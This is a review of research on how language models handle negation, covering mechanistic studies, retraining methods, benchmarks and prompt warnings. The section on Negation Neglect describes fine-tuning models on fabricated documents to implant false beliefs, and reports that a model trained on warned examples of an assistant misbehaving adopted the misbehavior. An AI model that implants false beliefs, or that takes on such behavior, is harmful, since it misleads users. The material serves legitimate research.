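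The GPT-2 study also shows that such a result can depend on the sentences tested. Al Mofael and colleagues used sentences with "can" and "cannot" to select influential heads, then switched those heads off. Their score, which compares the probability of the same word after a plain and a negated phrase, rose on these sentences but fell slightly on xNot360, a collection of 360 sentence pairs from outside the study. The score is also questionable because it treats a word becoming more probable under negation as correct. If a bird can fly, "fly" should become less probable after "cannot".

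Zhou and colleagues used only prompts with the pattern "X that is not Y" and did not test negations such as "unhappy", "seldom" or "nobody". Yoon and colleagues covered more varied questions but still inserted every negation by rule. Their largest model in this analysis has 12 billion parameters, and Zhou and colleagues' models have about 7 billion. Both groups focused on how a model moves directly from the prompt to an answer. A model that reasons in steps can write down that Madrid is the capital of Spain and use that text when it answers. It may therefore not depend on the same few layers to apply the "not".

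## What training teaches about negation, and attempts to retrain

During pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next word more probable. What it learns about "not" therefore depends on how much the word helps with those predictions, rather than on a definition. One popular explanation of negation blindness is that "not" helps very little.

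### The weak signal in ordinary text

Statements and their denials appear in similar contexts. "The food was good" and "The food was not good" both occur in restaurant reviews, near words like "waiter", "menu" and "price", and a model can predict most of those words equally well without registering "not". *This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues, 2023) argues that negation words therefore do little to predict the rest of a sentence, so training gives only a limited signal about them. The paper offers this as an explanation but does not measure it.

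Negated sentences are also a minority, though not a small one. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, ran an automatic detector on several large collections of English. It found a negation in 8.7% of Wikipedia sentences, 28.5% of sentences in books and 27% to 30% of those in conversations. The share was only 1.2% in SNLI, a dataset based on picture captions, because people usually describe what a picture does show. (Image-text encoders such as CLIP learn from captions, and researchers have retrained them on negated ones to compensate.)

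The billions of sentences used to train a model contain "not" very often, but they rarely contain the kind of negated fact that the tests use, such as "A robin is not a tree".

A single example can train a model against the word that "not" rules out, even though a negated sentence leaves many continuations open. This weakens the last part of the explanation, that no single example shows what "not" requires. Suppose a model that ignores "not" reads "The capital of Spain is not" and gives "Madrid" a probability of 90%, but the text continues with "Seville". The training error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. For any other word, the slope of this error with respect to the word's logit equals the word's probability. The slope for "Madrid" is therefore 0.9, so training pushes its logit down far more than that of any other word, however many cities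 could have followed.

But this seldom happens. If the model redistributed all of Madrid's 90% among the other words in proportion to their probabilities, "Seville" would become ten times as probable and the error on that word would fall by about 2.3. If such a sentence came up once in a million words (an invented figure), the average error per word would fall by only 0.0000023, less than it would from learning almost anything else.

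Researchers have tested the role of frequency in small experiments. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-2 needed a minimum share of negated examples before it handled them properly, which supports the frequency explanation. Kassner and Schütze gave BERT equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, but it still couldn't infer one form from the other. The claim about similar contexts is harder to test, because researchers would have to change the contexts in which negation appears across a whole training corpus.

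Pre-training alone can be enough for some recent models to handle negation. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether models could judge negated statements about cities and countries. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3, which had not been trained to follow instructions, judged them perfectly. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus did not, although classifiers trained on their internal vectors could separate the true statements from the false ones.

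To find the cause, the same study trained a classifier on simple statements without negation and applied it to the negated ones. It measured the separation between true and false statements in standard deviations, with negative values meaning that the classifier had them the wrong way round. The values were −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus, so this general measure of truth reflected whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the negation. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, the values rose to +0.69 and +3.05, and the models' answers became correct. The study did not check whether the models' earlier wrong answers matched the classifier's on individual statements. Still, OLMo 2 had evidently learned the information about negation during pre-training, when Zhou and colleagues saw its accuracy on negated prompts fall and partly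 recover, and later training taught it to use that information.

### Learning a claim from documents that deny it

Models can also fail to learn a negation from their training documents even when any careful reader would notice it. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) made up six claims, for example that Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. For each claim, they generated varied documents presenting it as true, then added several sentences at the start and end of each document warning that the story was fabricated and that nobody should believe it.

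They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each claim and asked each copy 50 questions in four formats. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true. The main results come from a large open model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and the results for other labels come from a smaller one, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

| What the model received | Model | Belief rate |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | larger Qwen3.5 | 2.5% |
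| Fine-tuning on plain documents | larger Qwen3.5 | 92.4% |
| Fine-tuning on documents with warnings | larger Qwen3.5 | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no fine-tuning | larger Qwen3.5 | 15.3% |
| No documents | smaller Qwen3.5 | 12.0% |
| Fine-tuning on documents with other labels, such as "fiction" | smaller Qwen3.5 | above 97% |

The warnings lowered the belief rate by less than four points. But the model largely rejected the claims when it read the same documents in its prompt, so it could understand the warnings. Negation neglect, in which a model mishandles a denial in the text it learns from, is therefore different from negation blindness, in which it mishandles a "not" in the question it is answering. Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen3.5 model showed the same effect.

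Stronger warnings didn't help much. When Mayne and colleagues put a warning directly before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim, the belief rate rose about as high as with plain documents. Correcting each claim, for example by naming Noah Lyles as the real winner, reduced the belief rate to 39.9%. Belief then remained highest for the more plausible claims.

Denying the claim within the sentence made the greatest difference. Mayne and colleagues wrote new documents for two claims, with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". The belief rate was 0% for the Sheeran claim and 7% for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented person, works as a dentist. The model denied the Holloway claim in open-ended answers but still tended to write "dentist" when filling a gap. When the researchers excluded words related to dentistry from the training loss, so that the model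 no longer learned to predict them, the rate fell to 1.6%. Most of the remaining "belief" therefore came from a learned association between Holloway and dentists. The placement of the "not" may not explain the whole improvement, because the new documents also described the claim as a myth throughout.

Other labels in the table marked a story as fiction or gave its claim a 3% probability of being true. Mayne and colleagues also tried the method on behavior, fine-tuning Qwen3-30B-A3B on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each introduced by a warning not to respond like this. The model adopted the bad behavior about as often as it did without the warnings, especially on questions similar to the training conversations. Not every model they tested did this.

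### Why the warnings fail

In a document with warnings, the sentence "Ed Sheeran won the 100m gold" is still an ordinary positive sentence, and training rewards the model for predicting each word of it. The model could learn to do this either by learning that such sentences appear only in fabricated stories or by learning that Sheeran won. Mayne and colleagues argue that models have an inductive bias towards treating the claim as true, meaning a built-in preference for fitting the data that way.

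A two-phase experiment used the smaller Qwen3.5 model and the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first phase, the model trained on the documents mixed with answers to 150 questions, in which it denied the eruption or didn't mention it. It learned to predict unseen documents as well as a model trained without those answers (the error fell from 2.00 to 1.12 in both cases) but continued to deny the eruption, so a model can fit the documents without accepting the claim. In the second phase, training continued on the documents without the 150 questions, and the belief rate quickly rose.

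This shows that the solution is unstable, but not why. The first phase may have suppressed a belief that the documents had already implanted, and further training may have undone the suppression. Alternatively, the documents themselves may push the model back toward the belief. Using unrelated documents in the second phase would help distinguish these explanations. Mayne and colleagues call their explanation partial and leave the origin of the bias open.

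In a short experiment left out of the paper, they described the claim in the user's message, used the usual document as the reply, and trained the model to predict only the reply. This prevented the model from adopting the claim at all. Perhaps it could predict the document by copying from the message and no longer had to store the claim in its parameters.

A listener may reasonably become suspicious if strangers keep insisting that a minister did not take a bribe, but such suspicion can't justify the rise from 2.5% to 88.6% in the models. It would also be just as reasonable when the denials are within the sentence, yet those denials had almost no such effect.

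A better objection is that the training method differs from pre-training. Mayne and colleagues trained on many documents about a single claim, and they adjusted small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters) instead of the whole network. Pre-training mixes each claim with vast amounts of other text, and the resulting models don't treat Harry Potter as real. The results were similar across adapter sizes, which answers part of the objection. The Harry Potter example is also less clear than it seems, since many texts plainly describe him as a character in novels. The experiments are good evidence about fine-tuning on many documents about one claim, but weaker evidence about pre-training.

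### Extra pre-training

If ordinary text contains too few useful negations, researchers can produce more. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, used grammatical rules to negate sentences from Wikipedia. A native speaker judged 94 of 100 sampled results to be correct. They then trained BERT to avoid the original word in the negated sentence, with a penalty called the unlikelihood loss:

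unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the word it should avoid. The loss is near zero when p is small and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

A negated sentence can be true, though. Without further information, nobody can tell whether "He did not advocate improvements on the river" is true, so penalizing "improvements" would make little sense. Hosseini and colleagues therefore put the original sentence first, as in "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___". If the first sentence is true, "soul" is wrong in the second. They also included pairs in which the second sentence repeated the first, and trained the model to keep its old predictions on those pairs.

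This loss penalizes the word to be avoided no more strongly than ordinary training does when a different word follows. In both cases, the slope for that word equals its probability. The advantage is that any suitable sentence on Wikipedia can be used to teach something people rarely write down. The loss also doesn't specify a replacement word, and raises the alternatives in proportion to how probable they already are.

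The table shows the percentage of negated statements for which BERT-base ranked first the answer that was correct before negation. The statements come from Kassner and Schütze's test. The middle column shows a model trained only to keep its old predictions, without the penalty.

| Facts | Before | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading-test questions | 8.6 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
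| Common sense | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Wikidata | 21.4 | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| Births and deaths | 3.8 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Average | 9.0 | 8.0 | 3.9 |

Hosseini and colleagues report this as a drop in the average error to 4%, with almost no change on the original statements. The 4% understates the remaining problem because it is a share of all statements, including the many that BERT couldn't complete correctly even without "not". On the Wikidata facts, the retrained model completed 29% of the original statements correctly and gave the same answer under negation in 12% of all cases. It therefore still repeated roughly 40% of its correct answers when the statement was negated, compared with more than 70% before retraining.

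Some of the new answers are also useless. For "Charles Nodier did not die in ___", the retrained model's top prediction was "vain", which completes a common phrase but doesn't show any knowledge of where Nodier died. In other examples the model gave a sensible alternative, such as "Microsoft" for a company that does not develop iOS.

The method did not carry over to BERT-large. With the settings used for the smaller model, the error rose slightly on all four sets. Training with larger steps lowered it, but accuracy on the original common-sense statements dropped from 19.3% to 13.6%. Hosseini and colleagues say the larger model needs more tuning.

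Hosseini and colleagues also tested whether the negation training had made the smaller model better at deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment). On negated pairs written by Hossain and colleagues, the negation training raised accuracy from 65.5% to 74.5% when the model then learned entailment from a small dataset, but by less than two points when it learned from either of two large ones. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that the longer training overwrote what the model had learned about negation. Mixing the penalty into that longer training didn't help.

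Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, instead use real text from Wikipedia. Their model is given one sentence and predicts whether the next contains a negation. They collected more than 1.8 million examples with 214 negation words and phrases, split equally among single words such as "not", phrases such as "no longer", and words with a negative prefix or suffix, such as "unable".

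Training on the words with affixes helped most. On CondaQA, a reading test built around negation, BERT-large improved from 46.8% to 50.1% with these words, to 48.9% with phrases and to 48.3% with single words. But the affix group is also the most varied, with 167 words, compared with 36 in the single-word group and 11 in the phrase group. "Not" makes up 42% of the single-word examples. Variety could explain the ranking just as well as the type of negation does. The gains are also small, and it is not obvious why guessing whether a negation comes next should teach a model what negation means.

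### Fine-tuning on negated sentences

García-Ferrero and colleagues tested whether many explicit examples would be enough to teach models negation. They generated 381,300 sentences, each either true or false, from WordNet, a database of relations between words. For example, "Bills are commonly part of birds" is true and "Bills are never part of birds" is false. Replacing "birds" with "human bodies" makes the first sentence false and the second true.

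Before fine-tuning, the chat model Vicuna-13B got 85% of negated sentences like the one about birds right, but only 2.6% of those like the one about human bodies, because it called nearly every negated sentence false. The negation did affect its answers, so this is not negation blindness, but it would have looked like understanding on a test containing only the first kind of sentence.

After fine-tuning on about 268,000 of the sentences, Vicuna labeled 95.7% of the test sentences correctly. Two people who checked a sample agreed with the intended labels about 90% of the time. The model probably scored higher because it had learned the dataset's conventions. The skill can also be narrow. In further experiments by García-Ferrero and colleagues, copies trained on only positive or only negated sentences usually gave the same answer to a statement and its denial. Both scored about 96% on the kind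 of sentence they were trained on, but the positive-only copy scored between 6% and 7% on negated sentences and the negated-only copy scored 4.5% on positive ones.

Training on one kind of negation sometimes transferred to others. A model trained on positive sentences and negations of a whole clause ("Kissing is not commonly done by engineers") scored 35% on negations of a smaller part ("Bricks are made of clay in no context"). When trained on positive sentences and the second kind of negation, it scored 95% on the first. García-Ferrero and colleagues emphasize the failures and conclude that exposure to negation doesn't produce a general grasp of it. The successes suggest that the choice of examples matters a great deal, but a model trained on just one of the 11 sentence patterns never learned to handle all the others.

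In existing datasets, a model can often ignore negation and still give the right answer. Hossain and colleagues examined 100 negated examples from each of three widely used entailment datasets. Removing the negation would not have changed the correct label in 76%, 48% and 52% of them, respectively. A model can't learn much about "not" from such data, even if the word appears often.

*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) introduces a set of examples on which this shortcut fails. A racehorse is a horse, so "The cowboy fell off a racehorse" implies "The cowboy fell off a horse", but not the reverse. Negation reverses this, because a cowboy who did not fall off a horse did not fall off a racehorse either. Each of the 1,202 groups contains six versions of an example. Some have a negation elsewhere in the sentence that does not affect the implication, as in "The cowboy did not fear anything,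 until he fell off a horse". Others have two negations that cancel out, as in "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse".

The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy, in percent, after further training on various datasets. DeBERTa is a relative of BERT, and the model tested here had already been trained on three general entailment datasets.

| Added training data | No negation | One relevant negation | Two that cancel |
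|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 5.0 | 91.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues' negated pairs | 91.3 | 37.0 | 70.4 |
| MED | 84.8 | 99.5 | 58.9 |
| MoNLI | 96.2 | 100.0 | 8.9 |
| MoNLI and ScoNe | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The first row is what a model that ignores negation would produce. Training on MoNLI, whose negated examples contain a single relevant negation, fixed that failure completely but introduced errors on examples where two negations cancel out. The model seems to have learned to reverse its answer when a negation is relevant, without accounting for a second one that cancels it. It did not react to every negation, because it still got 87.5% of the examples with one irrelevant negation right and 99.5% of those with two. Adding the ScoNe examples to the training data removed the new errors too. The test used nouns that were absent from training, so the model had not memorized the word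 pairs, but the sentences followed the same six designs.

She and colleagues also gave the task to InstructGPT without retraining it. The best prompt, with solved examples and written reasoning, reached 82% overall, compared with 66% for a program that ignores negation. InstructGPT got only 69% of the examples with one relevant negation right, and 43% when the sentence also contained an irrelevant one. But when it completed short stories in which the sensible ending depended on a negation, 92% to 95% of its endings made sense. She and colleagues conclude that it can reason about negation when the task resembles its training. The stories may also be easier, since many different endings are acceptable.

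### Strengthening the model's own correction

The methods so far supply the lesson from outside. Yoon and colleagues, who had concluded that "not" shifts a model's preferences too weakly, instead amplify the shift that the model already makes. They call the method Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. It computes the model's logits for the first token of the answer, once for the original prompt and once for the negated one, and extends the difference between them:

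target logits = original logits + β × (negated logits − original logits), with β ≥ 1

If β is 1, the target is the model's current response to the negated prompt. Larger values exaggerate the effect of "not". ALiT chooses β using m, the gap between the two highest logits on the original prompt, which measures the model's confidence. It takes the smallest β for which another token's logit exceeds the original answer's by at least αm. Yoon and colleagues set α to 1 and capped β at 20.

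Suppose the logits on the original prompt are 10 for "Madrid" and 6 for "Paris", the runner-up, so m is 4. With "not" they become 8 and 7. This moves the preference by 3 toward "Paris", but "Madrid" still wins. For "Paris" to lead by 4, the preference has to move by 8, so β is 8/3, or about 2.7, and the target logits are about 4.7 and 8.7. More confident answers get a stronger correction. If the original gap were 8 and "not" had the same effect, β would have to be about 5.3.

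Training then brings the model's probabilities on negated prompts closer to the target:

loss = D(model on the negated prompt ‖ target) + λ × (change on original prompts)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The second term, with λ set to 4, penalizes the model for changing its predictions on prompts without a negation.

The method depends on "not" already having some effect in the right direction. If the shift is zero or can't produce the required lead, β stays at 1 and the model learns nothing new from that example. Zhou and colleagues report that the shift was in the right direction in at least 95% of their pairs, which suggests that such cases are uncommon.

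Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on 14,951 pairs from PopQA and compared ALiT with three alternatives. Unlikelihood training penalized the original answer, as in Hosseini and colleagues' method. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to give the answer to another question of the same type, such as a different capital. Direct preference optimization (DPO) taught it to prefer that substitute to the original answer. All three also penalized changes in the model's behavior on the original prompts.

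Each cell in the table gives the percentage on PopQA followed by the percentage on the five other sources. Diversity is 100% minus the share of the most frequent answer within each category, so a low value means the model keeps giving the same answer.

| Method | Answer change | Category preserved | Diversity | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 58.1 / 46.9 | 99.7 / 96.6 | 90.9 / 80.1 | 78.0 |
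| ALiT | 96.6 / 85.0 | 99.9 / 97.6 | 86.5 / 76.3 | 77.7 |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95 / 89.4 | 54.0 / 57.7 | 75.2 / 84.5 | 78.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8 / 86.5 | 100.0 / 99.1 | 8.0 / 39.1 | 77.0 |
| DPO | 100.0 / 99.2 | 42.8 / 52.6 | 73.6 / 83.7 | 77.4 |

All four methods nearly eliminated repeated answers on PopQA and greatly reduced them elsewhere. Accuracy on the original questions changed by at most a point, and the average score on four general tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following fell by at most about one point.

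Unlikelihood training and DPO made models change their answers, but about half of the changed answers were no longer in the right category. A question about a capital, for example, might not get a city. Unlikelihood training doesn't specify a replacement. DPO does, but it rewards only the substitute's probability relative to the original answer's, which a model can raise by making the original very improbable without making the substitute probable. A weaker penalty might have kept more answers in the right category, since both methods pushed the answer change rate on PopQA to almost 100%.

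After supervised fine-tuning, the model kept its answers in the same category but relied on a few stock ones. On PopQA, a single answer accounted for 92% of the replies in a typical category. This may be partly due to how the model chooses its words. The substitutes in training were drawn at random, so the model can at best spread its probability over many candidates, such as different cities. If it always outputs the most probable one, a city that is only slightly more probable than the others will be chosen nearly every time. Random sampling from the same model would give more varied answers.

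A stock answer is a problem only when the question excludes it. When the original answer was also the model's favorite answer under negation, supervised fine-tuning lowered the answer change rate from 34.2% to 18.8%. In all other cases it raised the rate from 53.2% to 94.8%. Yoon and colleagues report that ALiT raised the rate in both groups, to 40.2% and 67.1%. These two figures are inconsistent with the table, where ALiT scored 85% or more, because no average of them can be that high. They must come from a different selection or weighting of the questions, and until the difference is explained, they are poor evidence of how well ALiT handles favorite answers.

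ALiT is no better than supervised fine-tuning at producing answers that both change and keep their category. Outside PopQA, multiplying the two rates gives about 83% for ALiT, 86% for supervised fine-tuning and 45% for the original model. ALiT's advantages are that its answers stay varied and its general ability declines slightly less.

The sources outside PopQA bring new topics, documents and images, but Yoon and colleagues inserted the same four negations into all of them, and each one reverses the question. A model could therefore do well by learning to change its answer whenever a prompt contains "not", even where the word makes no difference to the answer. Nothing in ALiT's loss discourages this, because the term that protects old answers covers only prompts without a negation. A fairer test would include questions such as "Which city that is not on the coast is the capital of Spain?",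 whose answer is still Madrid.

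## Prohibitions, entailment and step-by-step reasoning

To answer "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model has to avoid the well-known answer, Madrid. Other negated prompts require only a judgement, such as whether somebody should do something or whether one sentence follows from another. These prompts usually contain everything the model needs, so a strongly remembered fact can't explain an error. But they allow only two replies, which makes errors harder to interpret. The model may tend to answer "yes" or "disagree" whatever the question, or the question may have another reasonable reading.

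### An audit of ethical judgements

*When Prohibitions Become Permissions* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 16 models on 14 ethical dilemmas. The first version, from January 2026, reported that open-source models endorsed the prohibited action in 77% of cases with a simple negation and in all cases with a compound one, which it described as an increase of 317% over the plain wording. For commercial models, the swings were between 19% and 128%. A later revision keeps these measurements but interprets them much more cautiously.

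In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job for a store that would be easy to rob. The prompt gives the model the scenario and then a proposal, such as "They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery." The model has to return a structured reply that begins with a decision, "agree" or "disagree", and ends with a paragraph of reasoning. The prompt contains no question and doesn't define "agree".

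Elkins and Chun count a reply as endorsing an action if the model agrees with a plain proposal or disagrees with a negated one. A model with a stable view should therefore endorse the action equally often under both wordings, since one that agrees that a man should rob a store ought to disagree that he should not.

The table gives the percentage of "agree" replies, with the endorsement rate in brackets. The example wording is from the robbery dilemma, but the figures are averages over all 14 dilemmas.

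| Proposal | Open-source models | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should rob the store | 24 (24) | 25 (25) | 37 (37) |
| They should not rob the store | 23 (77) | 66 (34) | 79 (21) |
| They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store | 31 (31) | 32 (32) | 39 (39) |
| They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store | 0 (100) | 43 (57) | 56 (44) |

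The 317% is the relative increase from the first row to the last:

(100 − 24) ÷ 24 = 3.17

The same calculation gives 128% for the US models and 19% for the Chinese ones, so the range for commercial models is between two group averages and doesn't show how individual models differ. The calculation also compares the simplest plain proposal with the most complicated negated one. Comparing each negated proposal with its own plain version gives an increase of about 220% for the open-source models in both the simple pair (53 percentage points) and the compound pair (69 percentage points).

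### Does the audit isolate negation?

The simple pair differs only in the word "not", and the open-source models agreed with about a quarter of the proposals in both versions. A negation-blind model would produce these averages, but so would a model that tends to disagree with whatever it reads.

The robbery dilemma suggests that blindness isn't the whole explanation. The open-source models agreed with "should rob" 52% of the time and never agreed with "should not rob". If they had ignored "not", they would have agreed with both about half the time, so the word did change their answers, but in the wrong direction.

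The compound pair is a poor test of negation. Someone may disagree that the family should not save their daughter because it sounds heartless, and still oppose the robbery. In this dilemma, the open-source models always agreed that the family should save her even if that meant a robbery, and 98% of the time they disagreed that the family should not. These answers are consistent, so by the audit's standard they are hardly a failure of negation, even though they contribute to the 100%. In the revised version, Elkins and Chun acknowledge that the compound wording changes more than the negation.

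Elkins and Chun also had two trained annotators read 198 of the replies. Of the 102 the automatic measure had counted as endorsing the action, 39 did not endorse it, and in 25 of those the model's reasoning opposed the action. All nine sampled endorsements of simple plain proposals were genuine, but 26 of the 57 under the negated compound wording were not. After weighting the sample to represent all the replies, they estimate genuine support for the action at 34% with the plain proposal, 26% with simple negation and 42% with negated compound wording. Simple negation therefore didn't make the models as a whole more favourable to the prohibited actions.

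The 25 replies are still evidence of a problem with "not". Suppose a model is given "They should not rob the store", answers "disagree" and explains that robbery is wrong. The explanation is consistent with the prompt, but "disagree" would be the correct answer only if the proposal were to rob the store. In the open-source group, the decision contradicted the reasoning in 32% of the sampled replies, compared with 5% for the US models and 3% for the Chinese ones. The open-source models may instead have used "disagree" to express disapproval of the robbery, since the prompt never explains what they should agree or disagree with. But the commercial models rarely made this mistake, so the prompt was at least clear enough for them.

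*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), a very similar audit, draws the conclusion that the annotators questioned from the models' decisions alone. The open-source models it tested disagreed with "They should NOT rob the store" 80% of the time, which it describes as effectively endorsing robbery. It doesn't consider that a model might have missed the "not" and been rejecting robbery. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* still cites Elkins and Chun's original figures of 77% and 100% as endorsements of prohibited actions, without the correction.

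"Open-source" is a misleading label for the group that did worst. It consists of four small models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters, while the Chinese commercial group includes DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-8B, whose weights are also public. Size could explain the gap as well as licensing does. And not every commercial model did well. Elkins and Chun give each model a Negation Sensitivity Index:

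index = highest endorsement rate − lowest endorsement rate, across the four proposals

GPT-5.1 had the lowest index, at 0.18, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.71, higher than one of the four small models. The index also includes any difference between the two plain proposals, so a model can score high merely because mentioning the daughter changes its answer. The average was 0.65 for financial dilemmas and 0.36 for medical ones, but each field had only two dilemmas, so the gap may be due more to those particular stories than to the field.

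None of the proposals is a prohibition addressed to the model. A model that disagrees with "They should not rob the store" hasn't disobeyed an instruction, and Elkins and Chun write in the revision that their results don't measure compliance with instructions. Rana's experiment with forbidden words, the "Do not mention sheep" prompts of Mann and colleagues, and Jang and colleagues' instruction to give an incorrect answer come closer to measuring compliance. It is still an open question whether a model that misjudges "should not" is also more likely to break a rule.

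### Entailment in four languages

Entailment tests avoid most of the moral ambiguity. The model must accept a premise as true and decide whether a hypothesis follows from it. For example, "The bridge opened in 1932" entails "The bridge opened before 1950" but doesn't entail "The bridge did not open before 1950".

Vrabcová and colleagues built their pairs of plain and negated hypotheses from two English datasets. The premises in FEVER come from Wikipedia and average about 52 words, while those in SNLI are picture captions of about 14 words. A program negated the main verb of each hypothesis, the researchers corrected its mistakes by hand, and DeepL translated the results into Czech, German and Ukrainian. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that it was a fact checker, and the model completed "The answer is:" with True or False.

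Exactly one hypothesis in each pair is true, so a model that registers the negation should give the two hypotheses opposite labels. The table shows how often six of the nine models did so, as a percentage of pairs, first for FEVER and then for SNLI.

| Model | English | German | Czech | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 74 / 81 | 62 / 49 | 68 / 65 | 65 / 68 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 95 / 92 | 90 / 84 | 88 / 81 | 85 / 79 |
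| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 65 / 62 | 59 / 48 | 56 / 40 | 54 / 38 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 93 / 81 | 88 / 76 | 88 / 72 | 85 / 70 |
| Mistral, 12 billion | 88 / 87 | 84 / 75 | 81 / 69 | 77 / 66 |
| Mistral, 123 billion | 91 / 81 | 89 / 77 | 88 / 72 | 84 / 74 |

The first version of the paper seems to have swapped the German figures for SNLI and FEVER, so they are switched back here. FEVER has 2,600 pairs, and the percentages that version lists for German SNLI all correspond to whole numbers of FEVER pairs, while several of those it lists for German FEVER do not.

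These scores are far better than those on negated factual questions, though the two measures aren't equivalent. The Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters gave opposite labels to 89% of the English FEVER pairs, whereas Yoon and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-8B repeated 71% of its correct answers when the questions were negated. In the entailment task, the prompt contains the relevant sentence and the model only has to choose between two labels. A negated factual question requires it to replace a well-learned answer with a different one.

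The remaining 11% is an upper limit on blindness, because a model biased toward "True" will also give both hypotheses the same label. Opposite labels can also be wrong, since the model may have swapped them.

SNLI is harder for most of these models, especially outside English. Vrabcová and colleagues attribute this to its shorter, less specific premises, but its labels may also be part of the reason. The dataset treats two captions as descriptions of the same scene, so "A dog is running on a beach" contradicts "A cat is sleeping on a sofa", and the negated version, "A cat is not sleeping on a sofa", counts as true. A careful reader could answer False to both because the first sentence gives no information about any cat. A model that answered this way would appear negation-blind, since its answer would stay the same after negation.

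The abstract of the paper's first version describes robustness to negation as language-dependent, but the results section reports no significant difference between languages. A non-significant test on nine models is weak evidence that language doesn't matter, and every model in the table does best in English on both datasets. Translation errors may explain some of the English advantage. In one Ukrainian item, "A man isn't eating pb and j" (peanut butter and jelly) became a sentence about a man not eating ice cream with soy beans.

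### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

Changing the form of a negation can matter more than changing the language. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, if Savir must be at a party, it is probable that he will be there. The question can negate this conclusion with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that ...?") or a separate word ("Is it not correct that ...?"). The answer key lists "No" for both.

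Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". Some of the strongest models had the largest gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8% and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 from 77.6% to 13.7%. Sonnet answered "Yes" to 24% of the questions with a prefix and to 85% of those with "not".

A score of 17.5% on yes-or-no questions is far below chance, so Sonnet's errors were systematic. It may have treated "Is it not correct that ...?" as "Is it correct that ...?", which would be negation blindness. But English speakers also use such questions to ask for confirmation, and then "Yes" is the natural reply to a true statement. Kim and colleagues wrote "{not Beijing}" in braces to avoid this reading. The paper recognizes the ambiguity and treats the prefix questions as the unambiguous control. Both explanations predict "Yes", so the accuracy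 gap doesn't distinguish between them. Asking people the same questions would show how much of the gap reflects ordinary English usage.

The other question forms don't show which explanation is right. "Does it not follow that ...?" had the lowest accuracy, at 29.2%, which fits the confirmation reading because people often use that phrase rhetorically. But "Is it not probable that ...?" can also ask for confirmation, and its accuracy was 56.5%, about the same as for "Is it incorrect that ...?" A model that ignored every "not" should also have done badly on "Is it not probable that ...?"

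Many of the errors have nothing to do with negation. The researchers calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and for those where it is "No", and used the lower figure as its score. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50%, and leaving out the negated questions raised that number only to 10. The smallest Qwen3 model, for instance, answered "Yes" to almost everything. Researchers could easily mistake this habit for a failure to understand "not" if their benchmark contained only negated questions.

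### Warning the model about negation

If models overlook negation, telling them to look out for it might help. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, tried this on García-Ferrero and colleagues' dataset of true and false sentences, using a test set of about 90,000. They added one of four sentences to the question "Is the following statement True or False?":

- Distractor warning: "Pay attention to any negation and distractors (sentences that don't make sense)."
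- Word warning: "Pay attention to any negation (words like 'not', 'no', 'never', etc.)."
- Linguist persona: "You are a linguistic expert who understands the effect of negation words."
- Negation persona: "You are an expert in analysing negations in sentences."

Each model's answer was whichever of "True" and "False" it assigned the higher probability, so the models could not reason first. In the table, the first percentage is accuracy on all sentences, and the second is accuracy on sentences negated with distractors, which are misplaced words that make a sentence misleading.

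| Model | No addition | Distractor warning | Word warning | Linguist persona | Negation persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Granite 3.0, 2B | 57.8 / 7.2 | 60.9 / 24.3 | 60.3 / 32.4 | 60.2 / 16.7 | 59.2 / 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 66.9 / 19.3 | 68.6 / 26.0 | 66.3 / 30.0 | 64.4 / 23.7 | 64.7 / 22.2 |
| Qwen1.5, 1.8B | 53.6 / 4.4 | 53.0 / 6.0 | 50.0 / 16.6 | 51.9 / 10.9 | 50.7 / 10.8 |
| GPT-2 Large | 50.0 / 86.3 | 49.7 / 69.0 | 50.0 / 89.2 | 49.8 / 88.4 | 50.2 / 85.7 |

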